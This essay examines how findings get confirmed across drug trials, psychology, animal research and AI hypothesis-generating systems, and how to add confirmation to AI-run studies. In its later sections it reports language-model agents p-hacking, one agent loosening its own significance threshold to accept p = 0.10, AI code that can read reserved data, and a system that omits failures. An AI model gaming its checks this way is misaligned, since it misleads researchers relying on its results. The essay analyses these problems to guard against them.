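The draft guidance of June 2026 describes two ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine the trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial, which should enrol a broad range of patients, measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm, and give consistent results across other outcomes and subgroups. In that case, the early studies that justified the trial may be enough confirmation. FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

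The two routes offer different amounts of confirmation. Trials in a related disease are new tests on different patients. The early studies are the reason the company ran the pivotal trial, so they make it more likely that the drug works but don't retest the pivotal trial's result. The candidate-gene literature shows how badly a plausible mechanism can mislead researchers, although a measured change in patients is better evidence than a theory about a gene.

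FDA reasons about chance much as the Wellcome Trust consortium did, and may require a stricter threshold if a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. With a stricter threshold, one large trial can protect against chance as well as two smaller ones. Suppose the large trial enrols as many patients as two trials with 90% power each, and has to meet a threshold of 0.0625%, the chance that a useless drug passes both smaller trials. The large trial has 91% power, while an effective drug has only an 81% chance of passing both smaller ones.

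Neither a single trial nor an identical second one can reveal a flaw in the trial's design, so the FDA considers two different trials potentially more persuasive than two identical ones. For example, a company could test a diabetes drug first in patients who rely on diet and exercise and then in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. It is too early to know whether more ineffective drugs will be approved.

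### Four psychology laboratories

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Their laboratories, at UC Santa Barbara, UC Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Virginia, spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, according to UC Santa Barbara.

Each laboratory ran pilot studies on topics it chose and decided which results to put forward. It then ran a confirmatory test of each selected result with about 1,500 participants, and the laboratories replicated one another's findings. Every experiment compared two groups of people online, so the laboratories could easily share materials and recruit participants. In one experiment, people who saw a short McDonald's advertisement during a soap opera said they would be more likely to recommend the company.

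The replication rate was 86%, which the team attributed to confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. In an earlier project, Many Labs 2, only half of the findings had replicated. To test whether the difference arose because the new findings were more obvious, the team asked 1,180 people to predict the results of studies from both projects. Their predictions were no more accurate for the new studies.

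The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). According to the notice, the paper misstated what the project had set out to test and wrongly described its main analyses as preregistered. The team had also chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing data, and reported its data and analyses incompletely.

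Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had prompted the investigation with a critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They point out that replicability was not the project's original outcome. The team had planned to examine whether merely studying an effect makes it weaker, an idea that most of them considered implausible but wanted to rule out.

Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the team replied, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They planned to revise and resubmit the paper, and said they wanted to learn more about the pilot phase. In a comment on Hullman's post, one of the two critics rejected the description of the problem as an embarrassing mistake, and said the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper.

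The retraction undermines the claim that rigorous methods produced the high replication rate. Even with perfect preregistration, the study could not have shown that they did, because it included no comparable laboratories working without those methods. Bak-Coleman and Devezer made this objection soon after the study was published, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023).

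The 86% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratories chose their findings. Tal Yarkoni, who refereed an earlier version of the paper, explained that a high replication rate would be remarkable if the laboratories had put forward any significant result from a small pilot study, but unsurprising if they had put forward only effects they had already replicated several times. Hullman looked for the pilot studies' reported preregistrations and found only a handful.

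There were also only 16 findings. If 14 were reliable, which is close to 86%, the uncertainty range for that share would be about 62% to 98%.

The main fault behind the retraction was in the analysis of the findings as a group, for which the team had not registered a plan. The notice did not accuse the team of inventing data, and the replications are still evidence about the individual effects. So the retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings are false, or that built-in confirmation fails as a test of a single finding.

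### Confirming animal studies

Papers on possible new treatments often report a dozen or more experiments on cells and animals, each of which has to reach statistical significance. In *No publication without confirmation* (2017), Mogil and Macleod proposed requiring this only of the last experiment. Researchers could explore freely in small experiments without p-values, but before publishing they would need to run a "preclinical trial", a large animal study that tests their central hypothesis.

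The preclinical trial would follow a plan fixed in advance, assign animals to treatment at random, and blind the people measuring the results to which animals were treated. It would require a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05, and an independent laboratory or consortium would carry it out. If the treatment might soon go to patients, a further study at several sites would test whether it works in animals of different ages, sexes and strains.

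Mogil and Macleod estimated that the confirmatory experiment would need about six times as many animals as usual, enough to raise a study's power from 29% at a significance threshold of 0.05 to 80% at a threshold of 0.01. A significant result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about six in the smaller study (0.29 / 0.05) and by 80 in the larger one (0.80 / 0.01). A hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 10 would still probably be false after a significant result in the smaller study, but would have odds of 8 to 1 in favour after one in the larger study.

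The obvious objections are cost and delay. On cost, Mogil and Macleod answered that exploratory experiments would become smaller and that other laboratories would waste fewer animals and less money following up weak papers. They expected substantial savings but gave no figures. Most of the savings would go to other people, while the original team or its funder would have to pay for the trial.

They conceded that papers would appear more slowly, but argued that this would not slow discovery. To protect researchers from losing credit to a rival, they suggested dating a discovery from the day the two laboratories agreed on the plan. They also expected the confirming laboratories to be more neutral, because those laboratories would earn fees or authorship whatever the result.

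No journal in their account required such a trial, but some groups of laboratories have run similar ones voluntarily. In *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies*, Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues (2023) found 16 published by November 2020, on conditions including stroke, brain injury and diabetes. The median number of animals was 111, compared with 19 in 100 similar studies by single laboratories, which is close to the sixfold increase that Mogil and Macleod had in mind.

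Five of the 16 studies had clearly positive results, seven found no effect and four had mixed results. Six of the studies came from one American consortium that tested treatments for brain injury in rats. Four of its six treatments had no effect, one worked and one had mixed results. Some of the failures had practical consequences. For example, after a combination treatment for diabetes failed in mice at four laboratories, the researchers recommended pausing a clinical trial.

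Hunniford and colleagues could compare 14 of the multi-laboratory studies with single-laboratory studies of the same treatment. The single-laboratory studies had found a larger effect in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The average difference was 0.72 standard deviations, which is large. The multi-laboratory studies were also more rigorous. For example, 94% assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 57% of the single-laboratory studies.

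The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from using several laboratories. Better methods would have reduced the estimated effects too, and so would larger samples, because of the winner's curse. Journals may also have published the small studies selectively. Hunniford and colleagues looked separately at 11 single-laboratory studies by researchers who had also worked on the matching multi-laboratory study. Effects in the single-laboratory studies were still typically 2.5 times as large, so differences in who did the research are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

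Using several laboratories can also make estimates more accurate. In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) ran simulations based on 440 animal studies of 13 treatments. Using two to four laboratories instead of one made the uncertainty range up to 42 percentage points more likely to contain the true effect, without using more animals. Adding animals to a single-laboratory study made the range less likely to contain the true effect.

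For example, suppose local conditions such as food, housing and handling shift a treatment's effect by about half a standard deviation from one laboratory to the next. If one laboratory tests 60 animals, its 95% uncertainty range will contain the average effect across laboratories only about 63% of the time. With 240 animals, the range is half as wide but still centred on the local effect, so it contains the average only 38% of the time. If four laboratories share the original 60 animals, their local conditions partly cancel out, and a range as wide as the first contains the average 84% of the time.

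Coordinating the laboratories is difficult, though. Researchers in five of the 16 multi-laboratory studies reported obstacles, and all five groups had difficulty agreeing on a consistent protocol. Laboratories had different equipment, budgets and rules on animal research. In a stroke study at five European laboratories, all five had to keep to the spending limit of the one with the least money, and the researchers had to change their methods partway through. Geneticists rarely faced this problem when they retested a SNP, because they needed only DNA and a diagnosis.

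### Which conditions each field had

| | Genetics | Drug trials | The four psychology laboratories | Animal studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard measurements | Yes, for DNA | Mostly, within a disease | Yes, shared materials | Often not |
| Comparable samples in several groups | Yes, for common diseases | No, each trial recruits patients | Yes, online participants | Partly, each laboratory needs new animals |
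| Cheap repeat tests | Yes, for a few SNPs | No | Yes | No |
| Countable hypotheses | Yes | Mostly, each trial names its main outcome | No, unknown number of pilot results | No |
| Body able to refuse | Journals, informally | FDA, by law | Journals, but none required it | Journals, but few if any required it |

The power to refuse unconfirmed results seems to matter most for whether confirmation happens. Drug trials are by far the most expensive tests in the table, yet for decades companies often paid for two because they could not sell the drug otherwise. The psychology laboratories could repeat an experiment cheaply, but the project depended on four teams with an unusual interest in replication. Animal researchers had neither cheap tests nor a rule requiring confirmation, and Hunniford and colleagues found only 16 multi-laboratory studies in the years their search covered.

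That power is useful only if someone checks a paper's claims. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the psychology paper's statement that its analyses were preregistered. Hullman notes that, before publication, two reviewers had also raised the lack of detail about the pilot studies.

Cost affects whether a confirmation requirement lasts, and it was one of the FDA's main reasons for no longer requiring a second trial by default. Geneticists also became less insistent on replication, but they could rely on strict significance thresholds, whereas the standard threshold for a drug trial still lets through one in 40 ineffective drugs.

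To set such a threshold, a field must be able to count the hypotheses it tests. In psychology and animal research, nobody knows how many ideas a laboratory tried before it found one worth reporting. Mogil and Macleod's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a laboratory could explore any number of ideas but would have to choose one for the preclinical trial. The field would then need to count only the trials. If laboratories sent 1,000 false hypotheses to trial, about ten would pass at a threshold of 0.01, half of them with an effect in the predicted direction. Readers could allow for these false positives only if every trial, including those that failed, were on a public register.

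## How AI-generated hypotheses have fared when tested

Several AI systems now read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and help to test them. Most rely on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text. These systems can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory has time to test, so someone has to choose. To judge a reported success, readers need to know how many hypotheses the system proposed, who chose the ones to test, how many of those held up, and where the test data came from. As in genetics, retesting a hypothesis on the data that suggested it gives weak evidence. Data held back from the search are better, and a new experiment is better still, especially if the people running it did not build the system.

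### A second look at the same data

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses datasets and reports its findings with little human help. Soon after its release in November 2025, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. The paper rebuilt the analysis for each hypothesis and tested whether the genes Kosmos had named did better than randomly chosen genes.

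The first hypothesis was about p53, a protein that switches on other genes after DNA damage. Kosmos proposed that the activity of five other genes before irradiation predicts how strong this response will be. Across the four cell types in the data, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40), and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat called the hypothesis false, but "untested" would be more accurate, because four cell types are too few for any result to support it at the 0.05 level. Two unrelated rankings of four cell types agree perfectly, or are exactly reversed, 8% of the time.

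The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how 16 breast cancer cell lines respond. The correlation for OGT was only 0.23, which 34% of random genes matched. For CDO1 it was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.

The third was a set of 12 genes for predicting which prostate cancer patients would relapse after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, the set ranked them by risk somewhat better than guessing, and only 1.7% of random 12-gene sets did as well. But 37% of random sets had an estimated effect on relapse risk that was at least as large. Random gene sets often predict cancer outcomes to some extent, because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing.

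Nusrat and Nusrat counted one well-supported result (CDO1), one plausible but uncertain result (the 12-gene set) and one false result (p53). Their count omits OGT, which also failed.

Even the CDO1 result is less secure than it looks, because the test used the same data that Kosmos had analysed. A p-value of 0.0039 would be good evidence for a gene chosen beforehand. But if Kosmos searched 20,000 genes for a strong correlation, about 78 would be expected to have p-values that low by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that such hypotheses should ideally be tested on independent data or in experiments.

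### Data held back from the search

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that works much like a split-sample genetic study. It searches one part of a dataset for hypotheses, and its developers then test them on another part. They used ten datasets, with questions such as how to recognize fake hotel reviews or which arguments change people's minds on an internet forum.

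ExperiGen has two parts based on language models. One proposes a hypothesis, and the other decides how to measure it, runs a statistical test and reports the result. The first part then revises the hypothesis, for example to rule out another explanation. ExperiGen accepts a hypothesis only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the maximum number of versions it may try. This corrects for testing several versions of one idea, but not for testing many ideas. If the system tried 30 separate ideas and none were true, it could still accept one or two of them. The held-out data are meant to catch these false positives.

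In total, 157 of ExperiGen's hypotheses were significant in the held-out data, compared with 37 and 76 for two earlier systems. Sengupta and colleagues list the successes for each dataset but not the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from these numbers. They report that data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of them, compared with 20% to 25% for the earlier systems.

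The part of ExperiGen that tests hypotheses makes mistakes. Sengupta and colleagues gave it 20 hypotheses that published research had already supported. With their default language model, it correctly validated 70% of the easy hypotheses and 50% of the hard ones. With a stronger model, it validated 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones.

One example shows how held-out data can confirm a false hypothesis. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, Republicans used the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" more often than Democrats, and one of the earlier systems accepted it as a sign of party affiliation. But the phrase is procedural, and the majority party uses it about three times as often as the minority. In this collection, 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. A random held-out sample would have had the same imbalance, just as both halves of a split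 genetic sample can contain the same laboratory error. ExperiGen rejected the hypothesis after it checked a session with a Democratic majority, where the pattern reversed.

Sengupta and colleagues also asked five professors to rate ten of the hypotheses about persuasion that the system had identified as new. Each professor rated five, and they judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel in 88% of the 25 ratings. These ratings do not measure whether the hypotheses were true.

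The team then tested one hypothesis in a live experiment with a large consumer company. ExperiGen had found that website forms drew more sign-ups if they were centred on the page and had a soft shadow behind them. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis, then randomly assigned half of the visitors to the usual page and half to the new design. The new page produced about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400.

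Random assignment rules out the possibility that centred forms had appeared on more popular pages. But the experiment tested only one hypothesis about one company's website. Sengupta and colleagues do not report how many other hypotheses they could have tested, or how they picked this one.

### New experiments by the developers

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses in response to a researcher's question. It generates many candidates, criticizes and revises them, and ranks them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports several laboratory tests of the system's proposals, including tests of existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer.

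The researchers showed the 30 top-ranked drugs to oncologists, who chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The oncologists had preferred drugs for which laboratory evidence already pointed to a role in leukaemia, so the result reflects their judgement and earlier research as well as the AI system's ranking.

In a second, harder test, the researchers asked for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and experts chose three from the ranked list. Only one, a compound called KIRA6, had a clear effect. In the most sensitive of four leukaemia cell lines, a concentration of 10 nanomolar cut growth by half, compared with 180 nanomolar in a line of non-leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasize this 18-fold difference, but two of the other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. Those concentrations are higher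 than the non-leukaemia cells needed, so the drug could harm healthy cells more than some leukaemias.

Researchers also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In one leukaemia cell line, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects. In another, some drugs strengthened each other's effects and some weakened them, so there is no simple count of successes.

None of these leukaemia tests compared Co-Scientist's drugs with drugs the oncologists would have picked without it, or with drugs picked at random. Many compounds slow the growth of cells in a dish at some concentration, so three successes out of five are hard to interpret without such a comparison. Success in cells also doesn't establish that a drug will work in patients. One of the three successful drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial of people with relapsed leukaemia, although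 Co-Scientist proposed it for patients at an earlier stage. Gottweis and colleagues call their validation preliminary.

FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, tested its own system, Robin, on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in the announcement *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the team tested ten molecules for this effect and that Robin's analysis identified one, Y-27632, as a success. Robin then used the results to propose more molecules. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma. The announcement does not give the number tested in the second round.

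Both molecules block the same enzyme, so the second success is partly a consequence of the first. People also contributed more to it than the developers' description of an "entirely AI-driven" framework suggests. According to the newsletter article *Put the lab in the loop*, Robin searches for 30 drugs and ranks them, then people review the list and test the top candidates.

The paper *Nature* published in May 2026 included tests in cells derived from human eye tissue and a third molecule that works differently. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the developers want further validation before anyone considers ripasudil a viable treatment.

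### New experiments by other laboratories

The first well-known laboratory test of this kind used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now obsolete. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2025), academic researchers who had no role in building the model, asked it for pairs of non-cancer drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells. In the first round, three of the 12 pairs they tested did better than known effective combinations. They gave GPT-4 the results and tested four more pairs, three of which had a positive effect. The second round's higher success rate is based on a lower standard, because those pairs did not have to beat the known combinations.

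The most informative of the Co-Scientist tests took place in Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, looked for drugs against liver scarring. The study was only partly independent, since several of its authors worked at Google, but unlike the other tests, it compared Co-Scientist's suggestions with a human expert's. Co-Scientist suggested three types of protein to target, and Peltz chose two others after reviewing the literature. All five affect how cells package or switch on their DNA.

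The team tested drugs against all five targets in miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. The drug against the third target failed and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't work either.

This comparison favours Co-Scientist, but it covered only five targets and one human competitor. If two of the five targets were going to work no matter who suggested them, Co-Scientist's three suggestions would include both 30% of the time by luck.

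Accounts differ on how the three targets were selected. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Peltz asking Co-Scientist for three candidates. But according to *AI co-scientist an agent that generates research hypotheses aiding drug discovery*, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's 15 top-ranked proposals. Two successes out of three would be stronger evidence for the system if experts had not filtered its suggestions.

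In all of these studies, the team that obtained the hypothesis from the AI system also took part in testing it. Repeating the tests in a separate laboratory could reveal problems with a particular batch of cells or way of measuring growth. It would also correct for the winner's curse, which applies when a team tests ten molecules and reports the best one.

### Questions with unpublished answers

Researchers can also test a system on something new without running an experiment, by asking it a question whose answer they know but have not published. Using an unpublished answer matters because language models learn from published text. A model that names the right gene for a disease may have inferred the answer or taken it from a paper in its training data.

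In *Large language models identify causal genes in complex trait GWAS*, Shringarpure, Wang and colleagues at 23andMe used this approach to test whether language models can pick out the gene behind a GWAS association. They gave the models the name of a trait and an alphabetical list of the genes in a region, and asked which gene was the most likely cause. Most of the regions came from two existing sources, and another 403 came from 23andMe's unpublished GWAS of 23 traits.

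The table compares the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two older methods. One picks the nearest gene, and the other, PoPS, looks for genes that resemble those near the trait's other associations. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a method's answers that were right with the share of causal genes it found.

| Regions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PoPS | Nearest gene |
|---|---|---|---|
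| 641 from recent publications | 0.66 | Not reported | 0.44 |
| 1,348 from an earlier benchmark | 0.60 | 0.50 | Not reported |
| 403 from unpublished GWAS | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The language model was well ahead on the first two sets, but its lead nearly disappeared on the unpublished one. The older methods scored only slightly lower on the unpublished set than on the others, so its regions were probably not much harder. It seems more likely that the model had benefited from published text about the other regions. The 641 "recent" regions came from papers published between May 2023 and March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data extend to April 2024. Shringarpure and colleagues questioned the models about the datasets and found no sign of memorization, but training text can influence a model's answers even when the model can't reproduce it.

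However, one result suggests that the model did more than remember. Within the unpublished set, some regions were near variants that other studies had already linked to some trait, while others were new. The model scored 0.48 on the new regions and 0.42 on the known ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it had relied on remembering regions. PoPS, the older method, scored higher than the model on the new regions, at 0.52, and these are the fairest test of a new discovery.

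The answers counted as correct in this test were uncertain. Shringarpure and colleagues assumed that a gene was causal if a variant that probably changes its protein was also associated with the trait. Such an association is reasonable genetic evidence that the gene is causal, but not experimental proof.

The models did better on genes that had appeared in more publications. For one trait, the level of a blood protein called C4 in newborns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the obvious candidate, the gene C4A, and was wrong each time. Researchers made a similar mistake with the serotonin transporter gene, once the obvious candidate for depression. Newer models may do better, but testing that would require another set of unpublished data.

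Co-Scientist faced a similar test on a single question. A team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance genes, spread between bacterial species. They had found that these pieces use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that Co-Scientist took two days to produce hypotheses, and that its top-ranked one matched this unpublished finding.

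The answer was unpublished, but much of the material for it had been published. The team gave Co-Scientist the team's 2023 paper, which showed that the elements take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to infer that the elements can also use tails from elsewhere, which was still an achievement because researchers had missed it for some time. But the team had chosen a question that it knew had a good answer, which is a large advantage over ordinary research. José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, said in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately set the system a problem the team had already explored.

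Unpublished findings are also a good test only if the system has had no access to them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

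Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic had said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. Two groups searching the same public databases could also find the same enzymes independently. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart without seeing the model's training data and the instructions people gave it. A company that wants to credit its model with a discovery would do well to keep those records and let outsiders inspect them.

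### Why there is no general success rate

| System and subject | Proposed | Who chose what to test | Tested | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos, radiation biology | Not reported | The auditors | 3 | 1, and 1 uncertain |
| ExperiGen, held-out data | Not reported | The system | Not reported | 157 |
| ExperiGen, sign-up forms | Not reported | The developers | 1 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 30 | Oncologists | 5 | 3 |
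| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | Not reported | Experts | 3 | 1 |
| Robin, eye disease, first round | 30 | The developers, using Robin's ranking | 10 | 1 reported |
| GPT-4, breast cancer, first round | At least 12 | Academic researchers | 12 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 or 15 | Peltz or other experts | 3 | 2 |

Adding up the last two columns would be a mistake, because "held up" can mean a p-value below a threshold, fewer living cancer cells in a dish or more sign-ups on a website. The teams also chose which questions to ask and which projects to publish, and nobody outside these companies and laboratories knows how many other projects produced nothing worth reporting.

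Even within one project, the tested hypotheses are a poor guide to the rest. Of Co-Scientist's 30 leukaemia drugs, three worked, two did not and 25 went untested. Anywhere from 10% to 93% of the 30 could therefore work in the same test. Experts presumably chose some of the better ones, which makes the high end unlikely, but testing a random sample of the 30 would have given a much better estimate. Testing a few of the lowest-ranked drugs as well would show whether the system's ranking predicts which drugs work.

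These results show that AI systems can produce some hypotheses that pass a first test, but not how often the systems are right, or whether they are right more often than a knowledgeable person with the same laboratory. Most of the results came from models that are now well behind the best available.

### Mass-produced papers from a health survey

The teams in these studies deliberately tested their hypotheses and described how, but less careful use of AI may already be affecting the medical literature. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from thousands of Americans through interviews, physical examinations and blood tests, and anyone can download it. A researcher can pair almost any measurement with almost any disease, run a standard analysis and write up the result.

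Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found 341 from the previous decade, with about four a year from 2014 to 2021 but 190 in 2024 by early October. Twenty-eight of the papers each linked depression to a different factor. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of those 28 associations were still significant.

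Some of the 13 associations that survived the correction may still be spurious. The correction covered the 28 published associations, but not any others that researchers may have tried and dropped. It also can't remove confounding, which is a serious problem in survey data. For example, people with depression may eat differently because they are depressed.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. The surge came as AI writing tools spread, and Suchak and colleagues suspected a connection, but they did not show that AI had produced any particular paper. Paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, could follow the same template without AI. The associations are therefore not a sample of AI-generated hypotheses, and 13 out of 28 is not a success rate for AI. They better show what happens when testing and writing become much easier while the standard of evidence stays the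 same.

Journals have responded unevenly. Some publishers now screen papers based on open health data more strictly. Several journals published by Frontiers reject purely computational studies of public genetic data unless the authors validate the results in an independent group of patients or in the laboratory. No common rule requires independent confirmation of a new association from a public health survey. In many cases a first check would have been easy, because the authors had used only some years of the survey data, often without explaining why, and the remaining years were free to download.

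## Building confirmation into a study run by AI

A team that uses an AI system to search for hypotheses can retest them itself before publishing. The steps below adapt the GWAS design to such a study, and each has a weakness that it did not have in genetics.

1. Record every hypothesis the system tests, including those it drops. Geneticists know the full list of variants before a search begins. An AI system writes its list as it goes, and its later hypotheses depend on earlier results.

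2. Before opening the confirmation data, fix each claim, its direction and the exact test. A genetic claim names a variant, a version and a trait, which leaves little to choose. A claim in ordinary language, such as "this gene affects inflammation", allows many different tests.

3. Select claims for confirmation by a stated threshold. If experts or the system pick the most promising ones instead, as has often happened with AI hypotheses so far, nobody can calculate how many false claims to expect among them.

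4. Test each claim once, on data that neither the system nor its operators have seen. A newly recruited patient is new to everyone, but a language model's training data may include a public dataset or papers about it. Many claims have no second dataset at all.

5. Apply the criteria as written. A fixed formula decides whether a SNP has replicated. In an AI study, the model that proposed a claim may also write the test and judge the result, and so repeat its own mistakes.

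6. Report every confirmation test, failed or successful, and the number of hypotheses behind it. GWAS teams can post one table with the same columns for every variant. Thousands of differently worded hypotheses are harder to summarize, and at least one system leaves failures out by design.

### A search through 10,000 hypotheses

Suppose an AI system tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its tests have 80% power, and it carries forward every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05. It would then carry forward about 80 true hypotheses and 495 false ones, so about 14% of those carried forward would be true.

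The team then tests all 575 candidates on new data, again with 80% power. It uses a one-sided threshold of 0.05, so only effects in the original direction count. This leaves 64 true claims and about 25 false ones, so 72% of the confirmed claims are true.

Now suppose that 2% of the false hypotheses, or 198, reflect a bias present in both datasets and as easy to detect as a real effect. About 127 of them pass both tests (198 × 0.8 × 0.8), and about 24 of the other false hypotheses pass by chance. Only 30% of the confirmed claims are then true.

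| Design | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation, no bias | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Confirmation, no bias | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Confirmation, bias in both datasets | 64 | 151 | 30% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold and 3.5 times as much confirmation data | 64 | 127 | 34% |
| Confirmation in data without the bias | 64 | 32 | 67% |

The stricter threshold in the fourth row is 0.05 divided by the number of candidates. It removes nearly all the chance findings but none of the biased ones. A team with money for more data should therefore get data from a different source before enlarging its sample from the original one.

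The 1% and 2% in this example are assumptions. Nobody has measured either figure for an AI system, and both probably vary widely between fields.

### Fixing claims that keep changing

Software can log every test automatically, so record-keeping should be easier for an AI system than for a human laboratory. But a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discards, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research. The survey lists preregistration and full disclosure of the tests among the steps that current systems most often omit. Even a good log covers only one run, so readers cannot tell from it whether an operator ran the system ten times and published only the best run.

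An experiment in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured how much an unrecorded search can increase false positives. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any treatment effect. Over ten rounds, each model tried different ways of adjusting for other variables and saw the p-value each time. The models should have reported a significant effect in 5% of the experiments, but their rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%.

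When the models had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The researchers then reran these analyses on the complete data and kept the most significant one, and the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%. So the protection came from fixing each analysis in advance, not from the models proposing better analyses.

The team also has to fix in advance the rule for deciding whether the hypothesis is supported. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two AI agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. With only 20 runs per group, both changes could be due to chance. But the first agent also changed its verdicts, and in one run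 it loosened its own threshold to accommodate a p-value of 0.10.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out a loophole in preregistration. A researcher can run a released language model as often as they like, try many analyses, and then "preregister" the one that worked. The paper proposes registering an analysis for a model that does not exist yet. Public datasets have the same loophole, and a similar solution is to register the analysis for the next year's data.

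### Keeping the confirmation data unseen

A model that has learned about a dataset in training may know which tests will succeed. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, warn that in the extreme case this amounts to severe p-hacking. They recommend using datasets unlikely to be in the training data. Data collected after the model's training ended are safer still, though a new sample can have the same biases as earlier ones.

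The system's own code can also read confirmation data that it should not use. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built an isolated environment in which the confirmation file does not exist while the AI-written code is running. In tests, the code could not read the file even when it had the exact path. This works only for private data, because if a public dataset comes with a software library, code can rebuild it without opening any file.

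The simplest design is a single-use holdout. The team freezes its claims, tests them all together on reserved data and corrects for the number of tests. This assumes only that the reserved data had no influence on the claims and that the tests are valid. A system that learns from the results needs new data for its next round. Testing each claim on its own portion of the data avoids reuse but uses up data quickly. Splitting a biobank's 500,000 participants evenly among the 575 candidates in the example would leave about 870 people for each.

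A data holder might therefore want to reuse the reserved data. But each answer reveals something about the data, and the system can use this to choose its next hypothesis. After ten yes-or-no answers, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and the system could propose a different hypothesis for each. In the worst case, its next false hypothesis is 1,024 times as likely to pass as one fixed in advance.

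Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found ways to limit what the answers reveal. Their main method, Thresholdout, sits between the researcher and the reserved data. The researcher asks about an average, such as the share of patients whom a rule classifies correctly. Thresholdout then works as follows:

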